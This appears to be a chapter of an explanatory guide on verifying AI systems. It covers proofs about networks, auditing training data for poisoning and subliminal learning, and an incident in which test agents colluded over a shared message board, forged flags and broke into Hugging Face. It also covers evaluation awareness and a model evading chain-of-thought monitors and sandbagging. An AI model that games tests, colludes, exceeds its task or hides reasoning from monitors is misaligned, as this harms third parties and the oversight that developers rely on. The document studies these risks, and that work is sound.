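The programs in the competition don't use any explanation of why a network works. Mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups by finding reasons why the list had to be complete, rather than by checking groups one at a time. A person who understood a network might likewise write a shorter proof about it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. In the main version, the model has fewer than 10,000 parameters and takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them and count the right answers. This gives the model's exact accuracy, which averages above 99% across the models. With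 ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

The researchers had a better explanation of the model. The model compares the four numbers, gives most of its "attention" to the largest, and copies that number to the output. A proof can separately check that larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, by a big enough margin, and that the model copies each number correctly. One version needs a number of steps proportional to 64 cubed, which is 262,144, and still guarantees accuracy above 90%. Shorter proofs guaranteed only roughly 80% or much less. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models and found that better explanations led to better guarantees for proofs of the same length.

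The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. The model's parameters contain many small irregularities that don't seem to do anything. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof can't rely on that. Unless it accounts for them in detail, it has to include a margin for error large enough to cover all of them pushing towards the wrong answer at once, and that margin grows with every step of the calculation. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models, which have many more steps.

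Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to a different task in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025). Their networks take two rearrangements of five objects and compute the result of applying one after the other. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. When they tried to build proofs from other researchers' published explanations of the same kind of network, they couldn't get any useful guarantee. This is a good argument for the method even if it never reaches large models, because an explanation can persuade readers while leaving out something the network needs.

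Progress towards larger models has been slow. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, released AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers don't yet fully understand. The centre asks for an accurate estimate of each model's performance, based on its parameters rather than on running it on examples, which is easier to produce than a proof.

Proving that a network is accurate doesn't prove that it's safe either. A network that is right on at least 95% of 14,400 inputs could still be wrong on 720 of them, and a single input is enough to trigger a backdoor. To rule out a backdoor, a proof would have to cover every input, including the strange ones for which the explanation is least reliable.

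### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may be about probabilities, for instance that the chance of a serious accident is below one in a million.

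In the heater example, the owner cares about whether the heater starts a fire, not how many kilowatts it draws. A world model might describe how hot the wires get at each level of power, and the specification might be that no wire goes above 70 degrees. The verifier would then have to show that the heater's network never heats a wire past that limit, provided the wires behave as the model describes.

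At least one version of the plan doesn't require a proof about the inside of a large network. Dalrymple's research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, includes the idea of a "gatekeeper" that checks what an AI system proposes to do. A large model might work out a schedule for a power grid and supply a proof that the schedule won't overload any line. The grid uses the schedule if the proof passes. Otherwise, a simpler and safer controller takes over. Nobody has to understand the large model for this to work, just as people don't have to trust the agents that wrote Axiom's proof.

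The main objection is that something proved about a world model may not be true of the world. Suppose someone plugs a kettle into the heater's circuit. The wires carry more current than the world model allowed for and can overheat, even though nothing is wrong with the proof. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this problem is severe for the threats people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would need a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists.

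Supporters of the plan answer that a world model can be approximate. It can be conservative, allowing for any appliance that might be on the circuit, and can give probabilities where the science is uncertain. Engineers already certify bridges and aircraft with simplified models and safety margins. This is a good answer for heaters and power grids, where people know roughly what can go wrong. It is much less convincing when an AI system acts among people who will respond to it, or when the system is capable enough to find effects the modellers didn't think of.

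Another objection, that the work would take too long, has become much weaker since 2024. People used to spend years on computer-checked proofs of much smaller results than the classification of finite simple groups, and a guarantee for a power grid might need proofs of similar size every time the equipment changed. AI agents can now write 43 million lines of proof in 24 days. They could also draft the world models, but someone would still have to check those against reality, which no kernel can do.

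Finally, an AI system limited to provably safe actions can do less than its competitors. That may be acceptable for one that controls a power station, since the operator wants a narrow range of actions anyway. It would be very restrictive for a general assistant, because nobody has a world model that can predict which answers to which people will lead to harm.

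## What can people find by reading part of the training data?

Reading ten trillion tokens would take about 250,000 work-years, so people checking a dataset that size have to read a small part of it and draw conclusions about the rest. This method works well for common faults but much less well for rare ones, and even a few hundred harmful documents can be enough to change what a model does.

### How many documents to read

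Suppose a fraction p of the documents in a dataset are bad, and a reviewer reads n documents chosen at random. Each one is fine with probability 1 − p, so all n are fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one bad document is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the documents contain a phone number, a reviewer who reads 300 of them at random has a 95% chance of seeing one. The chance is the same whether the dataset has a million documents or a trillion.

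Now suppose a billion documents include 250 harmful ones, so p is 1 in 4 million. A random sample of one million documents has about a 22% chance of including a harmful one. To raise that chance to 95%, people would have to read about 12 million documents. At 750 words each, that would take 300 work-years and cost $12 million at $20 an hour. A large AI company could afford this, but its reviewers would see only about three of the 250 harmful documents. The rest would stay in the data unless those three helped the company find them.

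Reviewers who find nothing can still put a limit on p. The probability that n documents are all fine drops to 5% when n × p is about 3, so reviewers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. If a million documents are all clean, a dataset of a billion could still contain up to 3,000 bad ones, twelve times as many as in the example.

These formulas assume that the reviewer recognises every bad document. If she misses a fraction m of the ones she reads, her chance of finding at least one drops to

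1 − (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ

and the limit after a clean sample rises to 3/(n(1 − m)). A reviewer who misses half of the harmful documents has a 12% chance of finding one in a million, and needs 24 million to get to 95%. Her employer can measure m by slipping known bad documents into the pile, but only for the kinds of bad document that somebody has thought of. If the bad documents look exactly like the good ones, m is 1 and no amount of reading helps.

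### How few harmful documents can matter

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of **data poisoning**, in which an attacker adds training examples to give a model unwanted behaviour. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, each with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

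With 100 documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. A reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding poison that common by reading 3,000 documents. If attackers instead need a fixed number of documents, the poison gets rarer as datasets grow, and a reviewer has to read twice as much of a dataset twice as large to have the same chance of finding it.

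The study has important limits. The backdoor triggers a very simple behaviour, writing gibberish, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the size of Kimi K3. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor they planted, which switches the model's language.

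Later work suggests that 250 documents is not a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour in models of up to 4 billion parameters. After post-training, they saw no sign of it with 250 documents, but with 2,500 it appeared on 1.4% of test prompts in a single run. If 2,500 documents in a billion are harmful, people have to read 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, which would take 30 work-years.

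Adding clean data doesn't necessarily help during fine-tuning either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes runs with 1,500 poisoned examples and up to 400,000 clean ones. The unwanted behaviour peaked at between 42% and 62% regardless of the number of clean examples.

Poisoned text also has to get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an outsider who tries to place text on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into a training dataset. Few pages accept text from outsiders, and developers' filters discard most of the pages that do. After post-training on clean data, a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15% of the poison's effect, and one with 65 million kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more vulnerable.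 Neither team trained a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so it's unclear which trend would hold for the largest models.

### What audits have found, and why searching beats sampling

Many faults in web data are far more common than poison. They include duplicates, mislabelled items, personal data, slurs, and questions from the tests that developers later use to grade the model.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 0.1% (12.8 million items) of CommonPool, a public dataset of captioned images. They found credit card numbers, passport numbers and résumés. Scaling up from the sample, they estimate that at least 136,000 of the dataset's 12.8 billion images show people's résumés. That is one image in 94,000, so the sample would have contained only about 136 of them.

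CommonPool's creators used software to detect faces so they could blur them. In their own test, it found about 91% of faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real human faces in the dataset.

Random reading rarely finds duplicates, because the reviewer has to draw both copies. A 0.1% sample has a one-in-a-million chance of including both copies in any particular pair. A program can instead compute a short fingerprint of every document and list the ones that match. Developers remove test questions in a similar way. CommonPool's creators downloaded 16.8 billion images and cut them to 12.8 billion with programs that removed explicit material and pictures that appear in standard tests. Programs can find slurs using a list of words, but they will also return history books and court reports, so someone has to read some of the matches. Human readers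 are better suited to finding mislabelled items, since a program can't easily spot a wrong label without the right one to compare it to.

The best-known audit of an AI dataset was a search for images of child sexual abuse. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) examined LAION-5B, a list of about five billion links to captioned images. Developers had used the list to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) reported that another researcher had tipped him off after noticing keywords in the captions.

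Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, a program that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this let the team work without looking at the images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The real number was probably higher, because fingerprints only match known images and close copies of them.

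A random sample of a million images would have had about a 48% chance of including at least one of the 3,226, and a person would then have had to look at it and recognise what it was. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION withdrew the dataset, then republished it in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Removing the links did not change the models that had already trained on the images.

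The sampling formula shows why a directed search is so much more efficient than random sampling. Suppose a search picks out 10,000 of the billion documents, including 200 of the 250 harmful ones. Now 2% of the selected documents are harmful, so a reviewer who reads 150 of them has a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. This takes her a day, compared with 300 work-years for the random sample. In three months she could read all 10,000 and remove the 200 harmful ones.

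However, somebody has to know what to search for. A clue might come from a tip, as it did for LAION-5B, or from the trained model, if testing or an interpretability tool reveals something odd. If a model misbehaves after a certain phrase, its developer can search all of the training data for that phrase. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" partly because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and defenders can then examine both the data and the model.

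Random reading is still useful for checking how well a search works. In the example, the search missed 50 harmful documents, which people could find only by reading documents outside the search results. Of the two methods, only random reading can also find a fault nobody thought to look for.

### Data that looks harmless

All of this assumes that a bad document looks bad to somebody. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described **subliminal learning**, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

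1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They kept 10,000 answers.
3. They trained a "student", which was a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers. The student never saw the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

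Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when conversations opened with its standard instruction, and in up to 97.9% when training and test conversations both opened with an instruction saying it was ChatGPT. Someone who read all 10,000 training examples would have seen only lists of numbers.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours. The student model's preference for items similar to the teacher's favourite often rose too, sometimes by more than its preference for the favourite itself.

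A toy example shows how training on numbers can make a model favour wolves. Suppose that a model has an activation t, normally zero, and that it ends a number in 7 with probability 10% + t and names the wolf as its favourite animal with probability 10% + 8t. Telling this model, the teacher, to love wolves raises t to 5%, so it names the wolf half the time and 15% of its numbers end in 7. When a copy of the original model is trained to imitate those numbers, its own t rises to 5%, and it also names the wolf half the time. In a different model, the activation that affects 7s might have no effect on the choice of animal, and then training on the same numbers wouldn't make that model favour wolves. A reader who noticed the extra 7s still wouldn't know what training on them would do.

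Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found evidence for something like this in real models. They measured the average change that the instruction to love an animal made to the teacher's activations. This change is a **steering vector**, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Training on the teacher's number lists shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, the student picked up almost none of the teacher's preference, even though the teacher still had its instruction.

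*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the signal in the data depends mostly on a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those tokens during training mostly stops the transfer. But finding them requires running the teachers, because the tokens themselves don't look unusual.

The effect is fragile in its original form. It usually fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them, and not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also largely disappeared when test conversations opened with a different standard instruction from the one used in training. In the wolf experiment, the rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the test left out the usual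 instruction.

This is reassuring about animal preferences passed on through lists of numbers, but newer experiments have passed on other behaviors the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

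In both of those experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain more information than the numbers alone. But a student also got better at counting letters by training on ordinary text, in this case 11,000 answers to unrelated questions written by a teacher that was good at counting letters. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In all of these experiments, the teacher and student were copies of the same model, and the student did worse than the teacher.

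*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack that works between different model families and survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. The paper recommends auditing the trained model as well as its data.

People may still be able to detect a trait that they can't see in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the trait from the change in the student's parameters, without the data. It also mentions a method that recovers the trait from the data by automatically searching for a prompt. Developers can also record which model wrote which training examples, so that if they later discover that a teacher had a bad trait, they will know which data to distrust.

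### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

When a model does something wrong, its developer may want to know which training examples caused it. **Training data attribution** estimates how much each example contributed to a particular behaviour. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Training Mistral Large 4 cost an estimated $23 million, so checking a thousand documents one by one at that price would cost about $23 billion.

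**Influence functions** estimate the result without retraining. Here is the heater again, with the number at the front replaced by v:

power = v × max(0, 2x − 6)

Suppose training chooses the v that gives the smallest total squared error on three examples: 1 kilowatt at 4 degrees, 2 kilowatts at 5 degrees and 6 kilowatts at 7 degrees. The 6 is a typing error for 4. Training then sets v to about 0.69, and the heater draws 9.7 kilowatts at 10 degrees, over the 8-kilowatt limit.

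We can estimate how v would change without the bad example by dividing that example's pull on v by the combined resistance of all three examples to changes in v. At 7 degrees, the neuron outputs 8 and the heater draws 5.52 kilowatts instead of the example's 6, so the pull is 8 × (5.52 − 6) = −3.8. The resistance is the sum of the squared neuron outputs for the three examples, 2² + 4² + 8² = 84. Removing the bad example should therefore change v by about −0.045, and the power at 10 degrees by 14 times as much.

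| Example removed | Estimated change in power at 10 degrees | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW at 4 degrees | +0.13 kW | +0.13 kW |
| 2 kW at 5 degrees | +0.51 kW | +0.63 kW |
| 6 kW at 7 degrees | −0.63 kW | −2.67 kW |

The estimates correctly identify the bad example as the only one whose removal would lower the power, but they underestimate its effect by a factor of about four. The method assumes that removing one example changes the model only slightly, and here the bad example strongly influenced v.

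In a network with many parameters, the pull becomes a list of numbers g, one for each parameter, and the 84 becomes a table H, with one entry for every pair of parameters. The estimated change in the parameters is H⁻¹g. For a trillion parameters, H would have 10²⁴ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023 Anthropic researchers applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, about 2% of the size of Kimi K3. To save work, they first narrowed the training data to passages that seemed relevant.

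The estimates are also less reliable for language models than for the heater. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight.

Newer methods try to reduce the computation needed. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one version of a model slightly towards an output and another slightly away from it, then looks for the training examples that the two versions predict most differently. This avoids calculating a separate g for every example, and the results agreed well with tests on models retrained from scratch.

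Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that influence functions start from a single output, so they tend to find training examples with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Their method instead starts from a pattern of activations that represents a concept. In their tests, it worked about as well as ordinary influence functions and took much less computation.

Attribution is probably most useful for giving people a short list of training examples to read and test. They can remove the examples, retrain a smaller model and see whether the behaviour goes away. With subliminal learning, a reader would learn little from even a perfect list, because the wolf-loving teacher's examples are just number sequences. But if most of the listed examples came from that teacher, the developer could remove all of its output and train again.

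## What can people learn from reading a model's outputs?

The shop in the refund example can give its model a request from a customer who has a receipt but has simply changed her mind, and see whether the model grants the refund. Outputs like this are usually the easiest evidence to collect, but they only cover situations that somebody has tried or recorded.

### What a sample can establish

If the model refunds this customer, the shop knows that the fault exists. To learn how common it is, the shop could have people read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from last month. If 12 contain a refund that breaks the rules, the best estimate of the month's rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. If none do, the shop can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about 0.3%.

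These numbers come from last month's customers. In January, when people return unwanted presents, the rate could be much higher. Readers can also miss faults in outputs, as they can in training data, especially in legal advice or long programs.

Readers can learn more when the model works as an **agent**, carrying out a task by running commands and using other software. The transcript records the instructions, each command and its result, and usually the model's written reasoning. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the transcript may show whether it misread the request, confused two folders or was trying to free up space. Each cause would need a different fix.

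### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents sent each other.

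The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which they hadn't intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository and could see traces of each other there. On July 8 one agent began leaving messages in the repository. Another wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

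The transcripts suggest that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, though someone who knew only about the break-in might guess that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped to find records of other test runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test actually had no such check, so they could have cheated with the flags they already had.

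The agents' reasoning also shows that they knew the attack went beyond their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

METR could also estimate some frequencies. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share among the agents in the transcripts could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

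The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts probably couldn't have settled that anyway, because they record only what the agents did in the situation they were in. Such records may also be incomplete or inaccurate.

There was also too much text for people to read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and 32 work-years for all 1,300. The investigators had six days, so AI agents did most of the reading and the investigators checked what they could by hand.

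### Why a model can pass every test and still misbehave

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. A model that has it might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. This version of the heater does something similar:

power = 0.5 × max(0, 2x − 6) + max(0, x − 7 − 10m)

Here m is 1 when a tester has attached a meter and 0 otherwise. With the meter attached, the second neuron is off at every temperature, and the heater peaks at 7 kilowatts. Without it, the heater draws 10 kilowatts when the room is 10 degrees too cold, exceeding the 8-kilowatt limit. A tester could therefore measure the power at every possible temperature and never see the fault.

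Volkswagen sold diesel cars that worked like this. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced the pollution only then.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry into a theorem with three assumptions:

1. Testers see a model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test.
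3. There are two possible models that behave identically in every situation the testers see, but differently in others.

Suppose one of those two models is aligned and the other isn't. Any given set of test results is as likely from one as from the other, so testers can't use tests of this kind to determine which model they have.

The assumption of a finite set of situations is hard to dispute. To show that behaviour can depend on signs of a test, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to output one label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they said it was in real use. It chose the right label every time. But when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of cases and neither label in two thirds. So the model had learned to react to certain phrases. The experiment shows that a model can be deliberately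 trained to do this, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

Once you assume that two matching models exist, the proof's conclusion follows almost by definition, even without any evaluation awareness. Two ordinary heaters, for example, can agree at 2, 5 and 8 degrees and differ at 10. With evaluation awareness, more testing may not help. If a model can't recognise tests, testers who draw their questions at random from real use will soon find a fault that is common there. But a model that can recognise tests might have a fault that is common in real use and never appears in a test.

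A simulation in the same paper illustrates how large the difference could be. A program has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. There are always guardrails beside the bridge in tests, but only half the time in simulated real use. One version of the program is always careful, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful version failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In simulated real use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. The second version can behave this way without any concept of a test, just by responding to something that is more common in tests.

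The theorem also doesn't imply that the two models are equally likely. Testers who see only good behaviour may have other reasons to think a model is aligned, such as how its developers trained it. People normally reason from limited evidence in this way, though it works less well when nobody understands what the training does.

The best reply is that a model can only behave differently in tests if it can tell them apart from real use, and developers have some control over that. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit:

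V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference, across all behaviours, between how often a behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in real use. I is the mutual information between the model's input and the setting (test or real use), which measures how much information the input carries about whether this is a test. If the input carries none, I is 0 and the model has to behave the same way in both settings.

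For example, suppose tests and real use are equally common, and the model's only clue about which one it is in is right 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and V is at most 10 percentage points. A behavior that never occurs in tests could still occur in up to 10% of real conversations. If the clue is right only 51% of the time, the limit falls to 2%.

Realistic tests are a good way to rule out common misbehaviour. Researchers at West Virginia University found that Volkswagens polluted far more than they should by measuring their emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly test models on real work. According to Sify, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. It triggered roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

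But a limit of 2% is too high if the behaviour is sabotaging a power station. Developers also don't know exactly how good a model's clues are, and some situations are hard to make realistic without making them dangerous.

People can also review a random sample of real conversations. This avoids the problem of fake-looking tests, since a model cannot distinguish the conversations that will be reviewed from the rest, but it finds a fault only after the fault has caused harm.

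Evaluation awareness is common in current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes how it tested the model, Anthropic calls the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized." *Overview*, an outside guide to the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Interpretability tools can sometimes detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state, as in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

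A model can recognise a test and still misbehave in it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and they misbehaved because they were trying to get a good score. Incidents like that can change the conclusions developers have drawn from planned tests. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

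### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a **chain of thought**. **Monitorability** is how well people or monitoring software can detect a model's misbehaviour from what it writes, including its chain of thought.

The chain of thought is useful evidence because it is often part of the calculation. A model can do only a limited amount of work between one token and the next, so for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division on paper. A reader can therefore sometimes see a plan before the model carries it out, or see that a correct answer came from cheating.

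Written reasoning can also reveal that an answer is misleading. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Anthropic checked whether models would continue an attempt to compromise research. When Claude Mythos Preview did continue, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, which someone reading only the outputs would have missed. The rate was 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

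However, the reasoning may be incomplete or false. A model may write down only part of what affects its answer, and on an easy task it may not need to write any reasoning. Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating without mentioning it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

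Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. Forkast reports that a measure of this ability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. It also says that Astra uses recurrent depth and that its reasoning is much less legible than its predecessor's. Recurrent depth generally means running some of a network's layers several times before producing a token, so more of the work can happen in activations and less in text.

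eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's own description of the result as a substantial decrease in monitorability. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that models like Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors "under adversarial conditions", which mostly means when testers tell them to. Sify reports that in some of these tests Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing.

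OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in a secret code inside ordinary-looking text. If that is right, a model has to leave its reasoning unwritten to hide it from the monitor, which should be possible only on tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also says in the system card that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

This is moderately reassuring. A model that can evade a monitor on request doesn't necessarily do it unprompted. But the two findings are not independent, because if a model gets better at controlling the reasoning that a monitor reads, the monitor may raise fewer warnings even if the model behaves no better. OpenAI says preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. It is unclear whether it can do that while also making models more capable, because letting a model do more of its reasoning in activations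 instead of in text may be a good way to improve it.

### More code than people can read

Even when outputs contain all the evidence a reviewer needs, someone has to read them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) collects figures from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

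The companies don't publish how carefully their staff review this code, so Bodkin and colleagues collected proposed code changes from 2,135 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They compared early 2024, before AI coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The second and third rows come from dividing the study's totals.

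| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines of code per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Reviewers' comments per reviewed change | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers still look at most changes, but they write less than half as many comments per line as before. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, so most of the drop comes from changes getting longer. Some of the extra lines may be routine code that needs no discussion, and reviewers also have less to comment on when code is better. So we can't conclude from these figures that people are reading less carefully. But a typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in early 2024, and the time reviewers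 spend reading probably hasn't grown as much.

People review an even smaller share of the changes from accounts that submit in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of the drop comes from projects that joined the data later, and in projects active throughout, the rate in June 2026 was 44%. The study doesn't establish how many of these accounts use AI.

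AI use is hard to detect. The researchers found traces of it in about 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so the "no AI detected" column certainly includes some AI-written code. That may be partly why the comment rates in the two columns are so close. Reviewers at an AI company may also behave differently from reviewers on a public website.

### How developers review an agent's work

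**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found signs of it in interviews with 17 developers about how they oversee coding agents. Most of the developers were experienced programmers, and 12 used agents every day.

They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they had several ways of making it quicker:

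- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They ran tests, and if the code passed, they took it to be correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. This would usually count as a full human review, but he may not have known Go well enough to recognise a mistake. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

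Some of these shortcuts are sensible. The developers used them because they couldn't read everything, and a good set of tests can be easier to check than the code. One developer said he did read and approve every line, because other people's decisions depended on his knowing how the code worked. But the shortcuts are weakest against the faults people worry about most in AI systems. An agent that departs from its plan may leave that out of its summary, and code with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

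Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the same large company as the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now take on much larger tasks, which makes the code harder to review and watching the agent more important.

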